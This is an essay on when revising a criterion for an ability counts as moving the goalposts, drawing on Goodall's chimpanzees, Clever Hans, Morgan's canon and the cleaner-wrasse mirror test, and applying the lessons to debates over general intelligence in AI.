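# Fixing criteria for general intelligence in advance: what animal cognition research teaches about judging AI

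## When is changing a criterion unfair?

For more than a century, comparative psychologists, who study how animals perceive, learn and reason, have argued over what an animal must do to be credited with abilities such as planning or recognising itself. Researchers in artificial intelligence now have much the same argument. People who deny that a machine is generally intelligent are accused of making the test harder whenever a machine passes it, and people who affirm it are accused of choosing a test that machines had already passed. Both complaints depend on a difference between fair and unfair ways of changing a test, which an old case about chimpanzees helps to show.

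Jane Goodall arrived at the Gombe Stream reserve, in what is now Tanzania, in July 1960. The palaeontologist Louis Leakey had sent her to watch wild chimpanzees, and that autumn she saw them fishing for termites. *Jane Goodall’s original tale of chimpanzees still astonishes today* (Goodall, 1963) describes how a chimpanzee scrapes the soil from a sealed tunnel, pokes in a stem of grass, draws it out with termites hanging on by their jaws, and eats them. When the end of the stem bends, the chimpanzee breaks it off. Sometimes it picks a leafy twig instead and strips off the leaves first, which Goodall saw as the "first crude beginnings of tool making". When Leakey heard the news, he replied: "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man, or accept chimpanzees as humans."

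About two months earlier, in September 1960, Leakey had written in *National Geographic* that scientists once told humans from apes by brain size, upright walking or speech, but had lately tended to do it by tool-making. Reed (1963), in *New Light on the Origins of Man*, quotes the passage and explains that the criterion was meant for sorting fossils. Leakey's wife Mary had unearthed a skull at Olduvai Gorge in 1959. He named it *Zinjanthropus* and classed it as human because stone tools lay with it. The discovery that a living ape also made tools called that criterion into question.

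Leakey's three options involve an ability, a criterion and a task, which people conflate in ordinary talk. An *ability* is what someone claims an animal or machine has, such as self-recognition or general intelligence; here it was the kind of mind that supposedly sets humans apart. A *criterion* is a stated observation that is to count as sufficient, or as necessary, evidence of the ability; here it was making a tool. The *task* is what the subject did, which here was getting termites out of a mound. Redefining "tool" means denying that success at the task met the criterion. Redefining "man" means granting that it did, but no longer treating the criterion as evidence of the ability. Accepting chimpanzees as humans means granting that they met the criterion and therefore have the ability. A wrong choice can lead to *overattribution*, which is crediting a subject with an ability it lacks, or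 *underattribution*, which is denying a subject an ability it has.

People can resist a verdict without changing the criterion. In an interview published in *Jane Goodall* (Spanner, 2001), Goodall recalled that people at first answered that chimpanzees "just use twigs". That reply keeps the criterion and disputes the facts, and it is enough to answer that the chimpanzees stripped the leaves off the twigs.

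People disagree about how widely the tool-making criterion was held. According to Pitzer College (2018), the anthropologist Daniel Segal argues that Goodall's 1971 bestseller read later ideas back into her 1960 notes and wrongly presented tool-making as an accepted part of the definition of man. He has a point about the notes. The entry for 6 November 1960, reproduced in the Jane Goodall Institute's *How Jane Changed Science Forever* (2026), describes a straw being used but not shaped, although Goodall was calling the leaf-stripping tool-making by 1963. The evidence about the definition is mixed. The same page quotes Colonel A. Lane Fox, president of the Anthropological Institute, who in 1875 called the idea of man as the tool-making animal "clear, defined, and unassailable". Goodall also remembered learning the idea at school, according to the Jane Goodall Institute's *How a Woman Changed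 the Definition of Man* (2026). But Thomas Huxley had chosen speech as the defining trait, his grandson Julian had chosen conceptual thought, and Reed thought most scientists since Darwin had sided with them.

So tool-making was Leakey's criterion, but only one of several. An anthropologist who had always favoured speech could discount chimpanzees' termite-fishing tools without changing criteria. A charge of bad faith therefore has to name someone who held the old criterion. It cannot be brought against "sceptics" in general, because some sceptics held one view before the result and different sceptics held another after it.

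### Revising a criterion and moving the goalposts

*Moving the goalposts* means changing a criterion because of who met or missed it, without an independent reason. The change can make the criterion stricter to exclude a subject or looser to include one. A revision is legitimate only if it responds to a test flaw that would have mattered no matter who had passed.

By this standard, Leakey was entitled to redefine man. Anatomy and ancestry already showed that chimpanzees are not human, so a chimpanzee that made tools was a counterexample to toolmaking as the criterion for being human. The same argument doesn't work when the dispute is about whether a subject has some mental ability. Someone who says "This machine is not intelligent, so the test it passed must be faulty" is assuming the point in dispute. The critic has to explain how a subject without the ability could pass the test.

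*Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) gives a fair reason to change a criterion close to Leakey's. Archaeologists associate sharp-edged stone flakes with the technology of early hominins, the human side of the ape family tree. But wild capuchin monkeys at Fazenda Matos in Brazil also produce flakes when they crack nuts with stones and bits of the stones break off. Proffitt and colleagues collected 357 pieces from the nut-cracking sites, of which 333 were flakes and other fragments and 24 were hammerstones. In a statistical comparison with ancient collections, the capuchins' debris fell within the range of the Early Acheulean, a stone industry usually associated with *Homo erectus*, and debris left by macaques in Thailand fell within the range of the older Oldowan. Since the capuchins were trying to crack nuts, not make flakes, a sharp flake is weak evidence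 that anyone meant to make one, and it is equally weak at hominin and monkey sites. Proffitt and colleagues also report differences that a better criterion could use: the monkeys' flakes vary more in size and keep more of the stone's outer surface, and the monkeys mostly knocked them off one face. The worry about accidental flakes was not invented to exclude monkeys, since Darwin had already endorsed the suggestion that early humans first splintered flints by accident, in a passage Hawks quotes in *all the hominins made tools*.

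The definition of "tool" has also changed, for good reasons. In *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, St. Amant and Horton (2007) examine Benjamin Beck's standard 1980 definition, under which an animal uses a tool when it employs an unattached object to alter the form, position or condition of something. Under this definition, a chimpanzee that puts on a lost hat has altered its own condition, so the hat counts as a tool, which few people would accept. A bird that lifts a bucket with a loose hook is using a tool, but a bird that does much the same thing with a hook on an anchored string is not. St. Amant and Horton conclude that tool use should depend on how far the animal controls the object. The 2011 definition that Nishie (2015) adopts in *Use of tools and other objects* admits attached objects if the animal can manipulate them, and termite-fishing still qualifies. The proposed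 changes exclude the chimpanzee's hat and include the bird's anchored hook, and the reasons given for them don't refer to any species.

Leakey's later treatment of *Zinjanthropus* is harder to defend. He kept the criterion but gave the credit for meeting it to another species. By 1964 he and two colleagues had named a larger-brained species from the same gorge, *Homo habilis*, and they thought it was probably the more advanced toolmaker, with *Zinjanthropus* "an intruder (or a victim)" at its camp. The new fossils were evidence that a second possible toolmaker had been present. But Hawks points out that both branches are found with stone tools for as long as they coexisted, and that many researchers have assumed the most advanced hominin present must have made the tools.

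Segal's own proposal is that humans are distinctive because they invent the purposes of their tools. Fingers bring food to the mouth as well as a fork does, but the fork also serves an idea of eating properly that people made up. He published this more than half a century after chimpanzees had met the old criterion, but the timing alone doesn't show whether the change was unfair. That depends on whether he would apply the new criterion evenly. A stone flake for cutting meat serves hunger just as a stem for catching termites does, so the first stone toolmakers would seem to fail along with the chimpanzees. A defender who accepts that consequence is revising the criterion fairly, while one who exempts the hominins is moving the goalposts.

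An objection can be fair even if it applies to only one kind of subject, because some shortcuts are open to only one kind. For example, a language model's training text may have included the exam questions, which couldn't happen with a crow. The objection is fair if the critic would raise it against anyone with the same access, including a student who had seen the questions beforehand.

The blogger gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, uses a different standard, borrowed from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers postulated an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. Ptolemaic astronomers responded to anomalies by adding epicycles, which fitted old data but predicted nothing new. On this view, a critic may replace a test that an AI has passed if the critic specifies in advance what would count as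 success on the new one. That demand is sensible, but even an excellent new test may give no reason to discount the pass on the old one.

These distinctions matter for the dispute over *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, a machine with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* traces the term to the physicist Mark Gubrud in 1997 and its popularity to the following decade, when people wanted a name for something broader than a program that plays chess. People disagree about the exact criterion. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while others look for a human mind's flexibility in learning across many domains. A system might meet one of these criteria and miss the other, so two people could give opposite verdicts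 without either having changed their criterion. The article also repeats the standard complaint, from a friend of its author, that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike. That may be true, but the complaint applies only to people who had a criterion in 1995 and have since dropped it without a reason.

### What a pass is worth

Some arithmetic shows what is at stake in all this. A test has a *hit rate*, the share of subjects with the ability that pass, and a *false-pass rate*, the share of subjects without it that pass anyway. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.1, and suppose that before the test the probability that a subject has the ability, called the prior, is 0.2. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a pass:

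(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.67

Suppose 200 of 1,000 subjects have the ability. If 160 of those 200 pass the test, along with 80 of the other 800, then two thirds of the 240 who pass have the ability. These figures are invented. The table applies the same method to other rules for deciding who has the ability.

| Rule | Able subjects who pass (of 200) | Others who pass (of 800) | Probability of the ability after a pass | After a fail |
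|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sound test | 160 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| One test with a shortcut | 160 | 400 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Three passes out of three | 102 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Any one pass out of ten | 200 | 521 | 0.28 | almost 0 |
| Always one more test | 0 | 0 | no pass is possible | 0.20 |

In the second row, a trick lets half of the subjects without the ability pass, which raises the false-pass rate to 0.5. A pass had seemed to make the ability likely, but the probability is now only about 0.29. A critic who discovers such a trick and withdraws credit is being fair, because the false-pass rate is higher than everyone had supposed. A critic moves the goalposts by changing the verdict when neither of the test's two rates has changed.

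Requiring three independent passes cuts the false-pass rate to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, so success is close to conclusive. But the rule also fails 49% of the subjects that have the ability, so failure is much weaker evidence than it was with a single test. It lowers the probability that a subject has the ability from 0.2 to 0.11, whereas failing a single test would lower it to 0.05. Independence is also hard to achieve. A trick that works on one puzzle will probably work on the next two of the same design, and then the false-pass rate stays near 0.1 however many puzzles there are.

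The last row shows a sceptic who responds to every pass by demanding another test, and so denies the ability to all 1,000 subjects. Because the sceptic would deny the ability whether or not a subject had it, the denial carries no information, and anyone who hears it should still put the probability that the subject has the ability at 0.2. The sceptic need not be dishonest. At a hit rate of 0.8, an able subject still fails one test in five, so a series with no agreed end will eventually produce a failure (on average at the fifth test), and a sceptic who stops there has a real failure to report.

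The advocate's version of the trick is to run ten tests and announce the best result. A subject without the ability fails all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the advocate finds a pass to announce 65% of the time. A reader who hears of that pass and knows how the advocate chose it should raise the probability that the subject has the ability only from 0.2 to 0.28. A reader who saw all ten results, with one pass and nine failures, should put that probability below three in a million. The advocate misleads by leaving out the other nine results, which is part of the case for *pre-registration*, which means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, with a date, before collecting the data.

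In real disputes, people don't agree on which subjects have the contested ability and which lack it, so they have no agreed set of subjects from which to measure the two rates. People also start from different priors. After the same pass on the same sound test, someone who began at 0.5 should end at 0.89, while someone who began at 0.02 should end at only 0.14. The second person will look to the first as if they are moving the goalposts, even though both have followed the rule exactly.

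### Do people shift the line when machines advance?

People who accuse sceptics of changing a criterion unfairly often say that the sceptics feel threatened. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested something close to this in five studies, published in 2023, with 5,111 participants. They listed ten human attributes that AI shares, such as using language and logic, and ten that seemed distinctive of humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people supported this division: they rated humans above AI on all 20 attributes, but only slightly on the shared ones. Then, as Simmons reported in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), around 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read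 about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Later studies tested other explanations, including that participants were just trying to please the experimenters. In the last study, simply mentioning AI advances was enough to produce the effect.

Participants gave more weight to the attributes that AI lacks, but no less weight to those it shares, although Santoro and Monin had also expected them to mark down the shared attributes. Those attributes became less important only relative to the others. This does not fit well with the usual account of sceptics, in which chess or language stops counting once a machine can do it.

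It is unclear how much of this applies to experts. The participants rated what is essential to being human. Nobody asked them whether a machine had some ability, what would prove it, or whether a test that a machine had passed was any good, so the studies also could not detect an enthusiast who loosens the criterion after each new model. A person can come to think love more central to humanity while keeping the same criterion for general intelligence. The participants also had no published criterion to defend. Experts might be more prone to the effect because their reputations depend on the outcome, or less prone because colleagues can cite their earlier papers against them, but the studies have no data on this. The results are also old by the standards of the field. Santoro and Monin ran the studies before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and in a summary for the Society for Personality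 and Social Psychology, they ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened. Monin told Simmons that the effect was probably growing, but that was a guess.

To judge whether a particular revision was unfair, one needs to know what the critic said would count before the result came in, and what reason the critic gave afterwards for the change. Leakey is an easy case because he published his criterion two months before Goodall saw chimpanzees meet it. Even a proven motive would not show that a revision was unfair, since a frightened critic may be right that the test was passed by a shortcut.

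## Who should bear the burden of proof about an animal's mind?

The best-known shortcut in animal psychology let a Berlin horse called Clever Hans appear to do arithmetic. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten. Asked for the factors of 28, he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He also seemed to read German, know the calendar and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. Von Osten took no fee, and Hans answered some strangers even when his owner was away. According to *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), experienced educators put him at about the stage of a child of 13 or 14.

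Many sceptics were sure that von Osten was signalling to Hans, but they disagreed about how. One blamed his slouch hat, although another man who got good answers from Hans usually went bareheaded. Another sceptic blamed the movement of von Osten's hand into his carrot pocket, which later proved to have no effect on the horse. Others suggested smell, or rays from the human brain.

In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched von Osten work with his horse, Hans. Different members watched von Osten's head, his eyes and each of his hands. On 12 September they reported that they had found no tricks and ruled out unintentional signals of any familiar kind. They had met to decide whether anyone was cheating, and their report gave no opinion on whether Hans could think, but many people took it to say that he could.

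### What the blind trials showed

Oskar Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, ran the experiments that followed in October and November. By his account, the criterion was that if Hans could answer when nobody present knew the answer, then he could think, and the inquiry would end in von Osten's favour. Pfungst alternated these trials with others in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame the errors on tiredness or strange surroundings. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total.

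| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The answer had to be kept from bystanders as well as the questioner. In a series of questions about calendar dates, Hans got 4 of 14 right, and the stableman, who was standing nearby, turned out to have known those four dates.

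Von Osten said that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer because the horse could tell, lost respect for him and played about. On that view, no blind trial could count against Hans. Pfungst avoided this problem by using large blinders and having a questioner who knew the answer stand where Hans couldn't see him. Hans got 6% of 35 questions right, against 89% of 56 when the questioner was in view. An earlier pair of blinders had been too small. In 39 of 108 trials nobody could say whether Hans had peered round them, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten had counted such doubtful trials as ones in which Hans couldn't see the questioner, which made it look as if Hans could answer without seeing him.

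Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward a little to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, the questioner relaxed, his head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. If he leaned further forward, Hans tapped faster. This explained why the horse hurried through large numbers, which admirers had taken as a sign of intelligence.

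Finally, Pfungst played the horse's role himself. In the laboratory, 25 people stood beside him, one at a time, and thought of a number while he tapped with his hand and watched their heads. All but two made the telltale movement, usually by less than a millimetre, and none of them worked out what he was looking for. A person could therefore pass Hans's test the way Hans did, without doing the sum.

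These experiments settle how Hans got his answers, but they don't support the larger conclusion Stumpf drew from them. In his report of 9 December 1904, he argued that if four years of such patient teaching had produced no trace of conceptual thought, this supported the philosophers who denied it to animals, at least as far up the scale as hoofed mammals. But von Osten had in effect been rewarding Hans for watching a man's head, which is much easier than arithmetic, so Hans had little reason to learn to count even if he could have.

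### Morgan's canon

Ten years earlier, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had published a rule against this kind of overattribution, now known as Morgan's canon. The rule, as quoted in Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon*, forbids explaining an action by "a higher psychical faculty" if one that "stands lower in the psychological scale" would explain it. Morgan's dog, for example, could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident and had gradually learned to repeat the movement, though an observer might suppose that it understood latches. The dog had learned through *associative learning*, which means linking events with each other or actions with their outcomes.

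Morgan meant his canon to be less strict than many of his followers did. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* quotes his 1903 restatement, which adds that the canon does not exclude higher processes when there is already independent evidence of them in the animal. He also did not base the canon on simplicity. He warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science), and pointed out that the simplest course is often to explain an animal's behaviour as one would explain a person's. On one reading, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, he based the canon on evolution, reasoning that higher faculties develop out of lower ones and so must be rarer.

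The behaviourists, who wanted a psychology without mental states, later treated the canon as a ban on mental explanations. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, considers this a misreading. Most people now take the canon as a rule to prefer the simpler explanation, but Fitzpatrick points out that this is still ambiguous. When the evidence fits both a higher and a lower explanation, a researcher might accept the lower one or might only decline to accept the higher one. The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepted the lower explanation for experiments on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. He showed how simpler processes could have produced the results and concluded, provisionally, that animals lack the ability. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism". Results that fit both explanations equally well are no more evidence against the ability than for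 it.

An appeal to simplicity doesn't help much, because there are several ways to measure it. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal measured it by counting evolutionary changes. If humans and chimpanzees behave alike, fewer changes are needed if both inherited one sophisticated mechanism from a common ancestor than if each evolved its own. This kind of simplicity can therefore favour the higher explanation. An associative explanation may also need extra assumptions about the animal's past experience. Sober thinks parsimony carries weight only when background knowledge about the particular case justifies it. He doesn't reject everything in Morgan, however, and in 2025 he and Hayley Clatterbuck published *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for His Canon*.

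The better defences of the canon are evolutionary. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth argues that it makes sense to prefer processes already known to be widespread, such as simple conditioning, to ones that are probably rare. The philosopher Adrian Currie similarly reads the canon as a preference for ancient and easily evolved traits, which are more likely to turn up in any given species. These are reasonable arguments about prior probability, but that probability varies between species. Metacognition is unlikely in a fruit fly, with its tiny brain, but considerably more likely in a close relative of humans, the only species known to have it.

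Irina Mikhalevich, another philosopher, sees a risk of circular reasoning. If researchers attribute every result that fits both explanations to associative learning, it will look more common than it is, and they will then use its apparent frequency as a reason to keep favoring it.

Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a rule he calls Evidentialism, under which nobody should endorse an explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it over the alternatives. His example is Karl von Frisch, who took decades to establish that honeybees communicate the location of food by dancing. Throughout that time there was a simpler explanation, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers, and Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would have missed the discovery if he had accepted it. This is a fair objection to accepting the lower explanation by default, but a weaker one to withholding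 judgement, because that would not have stopped von Frisch from investigating.

In a 2021 survey of animal-cognition researchers, *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, over 70% agreed that the canon is important for interpreting experiments. Their written comments showed that they understood it in different ways, so a scientist who cites the canon against a claim has to say which version they mean and why it applies.

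### Why a denial is not a null hypothesis

A statistical null hypothesis is much narrower than "the animal lacks this ability", though sceptics sometimes call that the null hypothesis, as if statistics obliged everyone to start there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of crows that drop nuts on roads. To test whether they use cars as nutcrackers, a researcher might compare how often they drop nuts when a car is coming and when none is. The null hypothesis is that approaching cars make no difference, and that any gap between the two counts comes from other things, such as the time of day or the distance to the nearest nut tree. The researcher can estimate how large a gap those things would usually produce, and reject the null if the real gap is much larger.

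"Crows do not understand cars" is one explanation among several, and Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argued in 2014 that sceptics need to justify starting from it rather than its opposite. William Bausman and Marta Halina added in 2018 that a statistical null hypothesis is privileged because of the experiment's design and the test statistic. There is no test statistic for choosing between associative learning and causal reasoning, so neither explanation is privileged in this way.

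Clever Hans, for example, tapped the correct number for about 41 of 42 numerals when the questioner knew the answer, which rules out luck. Anyone who took "Hans cannot read" as the null hypothesis would have had to reject it and conclude that he could. But the result showed only that his taps depended on something, and it took further experiments to find out what.

### Explanations that cannot lose

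Tobias Starzak and Russell Gray complained in 2021 of a "familiar refrain" in the field, the question of whether an animal has a complex ability or whether something simpler, such as associative learning, explains its behaviour. The question is useful if either answer could turn out wrong, which is no longer the case when sceptics write the associative explanation after seeing each result. In the dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know, sceptics could always suggest that the animals had learned a different rule about behaviour for each experiment. Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers objected in 2013 that this approach "predicts" findings only after somebody has made them.

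A sceptic can always write a list of rules that would produce an animal's results without understanding. If that were enough to dismiss the results, a chimpanzee that did understand others could never prove it, just as no blind trial could count against Hans if every wrong answer could be put down to his playing about. Pfungst's explanation was also a "lower" one, but it could have been proved wrong. It implied that Hans would tap 20 when the right answer was 13, and a tap of 13 would have refuted it.

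*Reasoning versus association in animal cognition*, the introduction to a set of journal articles on the stalemate, expresses doubt that a general preference for prediction over after-the-fact explanation will end it. That is probably right, since a test can only distinguish between two explanations if they predict different results. Researchers have to work out where the predictions differ, and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives a good example of how easily they can forget to.

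*Simple Minds* (Heyes, 2011) discusses an experiment by Victoria Horner and colleagues with six female chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee picked a coloured token from a bucket. One colour earned a piece of banana for her alone, and the other earned a piece for her and a piece for a partner next door. The chimpanzees favoured the colour that fed both, but chose at random when the next enclosure was empty. Horner's team took this as evidence that the chimpanzees were sensitive to the needs of others. However, the banana came wrapped in noisy paper. A chimpanzee who has often heard rustling just before eating banana may come to like the sound, much as Pavlov's dogs came to respond to a bell. The token that fed both produced two lots of rustling, and the other produced only one. When the next enclosure was empty, both tokens produced the same amount of rustling, which could explain why the chimpanzees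 then showed no preference.

Horner's team did not design the experiment to separate these explanations, but it would be easy to do so. They could wrap the partner's banana in something silent. Chimpanzees should then still favour the generous token if they care about their partners, but not if they merely like the noise.

Heyes argues that associative learning should be treated as "a contender" and not as "a default winner". It deserves to be a contender because researchers have found it in every major animal group they have examined, including in honeybees, snails and flatworms. Mikhalevich's worry about circularity applies less to this evidence, because much of it comes from effects characteristic of associative learning. In blocking, for example, an animal that already knows that a light predicts food learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light. Still, even if a species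 can learn by association, its members may perform a particular clever feat in some other way.

Shettleworth makes the same case by looking at human behaviour too. A crow's apparent flash of insight may be part of its natural behaviour, or a response to cues in front of it. But she also points out that research keeps finding simple, unconscious and sometimes irrational processes behind human behaviour. A sceptic who explains away the crow's success therefore ought to ask how well a person's success would hold up under the same scrutiny.

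### Holding humans to the same standard

Sceptics often skip that question, a mistake that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation* in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*. The term means setting the criterion for an ability at the human level while exaggerating what humans do. One of his examples is episodic memory, the memory of particular past events. Some sceptics say an animal has episodic memory only if it consciously replays the past. But human memory is largely a reconstruction, and people with memory disorders sincerely report remembering things that never happened. Similarly, the psychologist Daniel Povinelli required chimpanzees to reason abstractly about other minds across many kinds of situation, while conceding that human adults seldom do so in everyday life.

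As a remedy, Buckner adopts David Hume's rule that any explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals should apply to both. Under this rule, researchers should use criteria that they can apply fairly to both, and be as sceptical of human successes as of animal ones. Christophe Boesch's review, which Buckner cites, shows that experimenters have often fallen short of this standard when comparing captive chimpanzees with free-living humans. The humans dealt with their own species, sometimes with a parent nearby, while the chimpanzees dealt with another species and had no parent present. Some of the materials were familiar only to the humans.

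The rule doesn't guarantee that animals will pass. A criterion can be fair even if most people meet it and no chimpanzee does. A researcher may also reasonably want to study the best that humans can do, but it is a mistake to say that only the best counts as having the ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* extends this complaint to machines, arguing that critics have examined the performance of AI systems closely but have given little attention to how the human comparison was chosen and scored.

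### The dogs and the moving container

A test can also lead researchers to miss an ability that an animal has, the opposite of the mistake made with Hans. Object permanence is the ability to keep track of an object that has gone out of sight. In a common test of it, an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the animal the empty container. An animal that has kept track of the reward should look behind the screen. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz recount in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) that dogs did badly on this test, and that early researchers concluded they lacked object permanence. Later work showed that the moving container distracted the dogs, which tracked it instead of the reward. Several independent measures now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

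The early researchers made a common mistake about how strongly a failed test counts against an ability. In the earlier example, failing one sound test lowered the probability of the ability from 0.2 to 0.05. But if a distraction makes most of the able animals fail too, so that the hit rate drops from 0.8 to 0.2, a failure lowers the probability only to about 0.18. Anyone who denies that an animal has an ability therefore needs evidence too. Someone who says that dogs lack object permanence has to show that a dog with the ability would probably have passed the test.

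Voudouris and colleagues describe a similar error about language models. Because the models often got sums with very large numbers wrong, one might have concluded that they could not handle numbers at all. A language model receives text in chunks called tokens rather than one character at a time. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, which makes it hard to line up the digits of a long sum. When researchers reduced this problem, the models did much better.

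## What happened when a fish passed the mirror test?

Dogs also fail the mirror test, or mark test, the best-known test of whether an animal recognises itself. A researcher puts a coloured mark on an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it touches or rubs the place. For decades the few species that passed were apes and other large-brained animals, and many psychologists took a pass as evidence of self-awareness. Then Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019) reported in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* that the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish about six centimetres long, had passed too. Readers could accept this as evidence that the fish was self-aware or revise what they took a pass to show, much the same choice as Leakey had faced over the chimpanzees' tools.

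### Gallup's chimpanzees

The American psychologist Gordon Gallup published the test in 1970. According to Distillations' *Extended Family* (2026), he gave mirrors to four chimpanzees housed alone. At first they threatened their reflections and called to them. After a few days they used the mirror to groom, to pick food from their teeth and to look at parts of their bodies they had never seen. After ten days Gallup anaesthetised them and put an odourless red dye on one eyebrow and one ear. When they saw themselves in the mirror again, all four touched the dried dye, and one then sniffed its fingers.

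The chimpanzees had slept through the marking and could not smell the dye, so Gallup reasoned that they could only have discovered the marks by looking in the mirror. A chimpanzee that took its reflection for a stranger would have had no reason to reach for its own eyebrow. He also marked two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror, and neither inspected its marks during 30 minutes in front of one (recounted in Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022, *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*). Macaques of three species kept treating their reflections as strangers, and Gallup suggested that self-recognition might not extend beyond humans and the great apes.

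In the 1970 paper, Gallup claimed only that a pass showed self-recognition. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary point out in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (2025) that he later inferred much more from a pass, including the ability to imagine one's own past and future, to attribute thoughts to others and to reflect on death. The criterion did not change as he added these claims, and running the test on more animals could not show whether they were justified.

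In 1981 the behaviourist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues tried to show that training alone could enable an animal to pass the test. They rewarded three pigeons for using a mirror to find and peck at marks on the walls of their enclosure. The birds then pecked at dots on their own chests, which a bib hid from direct view. Gallup replied that this was like teaching someone the answers to an IQ test. From then on he required animals to respond spontaneously, and only after they had stopped treating the reflection as another animal and started using it to explore their bodies. The revision was legitimate, because training could let any species pass without recognising itself.

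By 2018 researchers had also claimed that orangutans, bottlenose dolphins, magpies and an Asian elephant passed. Monkeys, lesser apes, parrots, dogs, cats and pandas had failed. Gorillas mostly failed, but Koko, whom humans had raised, passed. Many individuals of successful species also failed, including two of three elephants and three of five magpies. About 65% of human infants pass by 18 months. Gallup had rejected some of these claims well before anyone tested a wrasse. He thought the dolphins, which twisted to look at their marks but could not touch them, might only have been curious.

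### Ten cleaner wrasse

Masanori Kohda, a biologist in Osaka, first tried a cichlid called the masked julie, which took little notice of its mark. He told Distillations that he looked for a mark it would care about before realising he could try a different fish instead. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish, so a small brown spot ought to interest them. Choosing a motivated species is sensible, because an animal that recognises itself but doesn't care about paint will fail. But a fish that has evolved to notice brown spots might also react to one in a mirror without knowing whose throat it is on. The choice could therefore make both true and false passes more likely.

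Kohda and colleagues gave mirrors to ten wild-caught fish and looked for three phases that researchers had described in other species. First, seven of the ten attacked their reflections, mostly on day one, and had stopped by day seven. Next came odd, repetitive movements, such as dashing along the glass or approaching it upside down, about 36 times an hour on days three and four. The team interpreted these as contingency testing, in which an animal moves to find out whether the reflection moves with it. Fish that faced a real neighbour through glass did not make these movements. Finally, the fish spent more time close to the mirror without attacking it, in positions from which they could have looked at themselves.

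Wrasse have no hands to touch a mark with, but many fish scrape themselves on rocks or sand to remove parasites, so the team treated scraping as the equivalent of touching. They injected gel under the skin of eight fish, four of them on the throat, which a wrasse cannot see without a mirror. They used transparent gel first, as a sham mark, to find out whether the injection itself caused scraping. Then they injected brown gel and watched the fish with the mirror covered and then uncovered. None of the four throat-marked fish scraped its throat before the marking, with the sham mark, or with the brown mark while the mirror was covered. After the mirror was uncovered, three of the four did, 37 times in all.

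The later debate mostly passed over two problems with this result. First, the other four fish, which were marked on the side of the head, scraped there more often once they could see the marks. But wrasse scrape their faces anyway, so the team counted only throat-scraping, on the grounds that it never happened outside the final condition. That is close to choosing a measure because it gave the right answer. Second, the paper says the three successful fish went through all the earlier phases, but its table of odd movements lists seven fish, and the one that scraped most is missing. If a fish had to complete the phases and then scrape, only two of the four throat-marked fish passed.

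Kohda and colleagues discussed three readings of their result. The first was that the fish had not passed, because the scraping was not directed at their own bodies. The second, which follows Gallup's interpretation, was that the fish had passed and were self-aware. The researchers preferred the third, that the fish had passed but that this did not show self-awareness, because a wrasse might come to treat the reflection as its own body without being able to think about itself. They added that the same result cannot be evidence of self-awareness in one group of animals and not in another, so anyone who agreed with them also had to give less weight to the chimpanzee evidence. They also warned that refusing to count scraping risked "moving goal posts", since other researchers had accepted it as self-directed in mammals.

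According to Distillations, *Science* asked for additional tests, which the team carried out, and then rejected the paper. The team learned afterwards that Gallup had joined the reviewers late. *PLOS Biology* published the paper with an unusual editor's note. In it, the journal said that experts had reviewed the paper both positively and negatively, and referred readers to a commentary by the paper's academic editor, the primatologist Frans de Waal.

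### Which objections were older than the fish?

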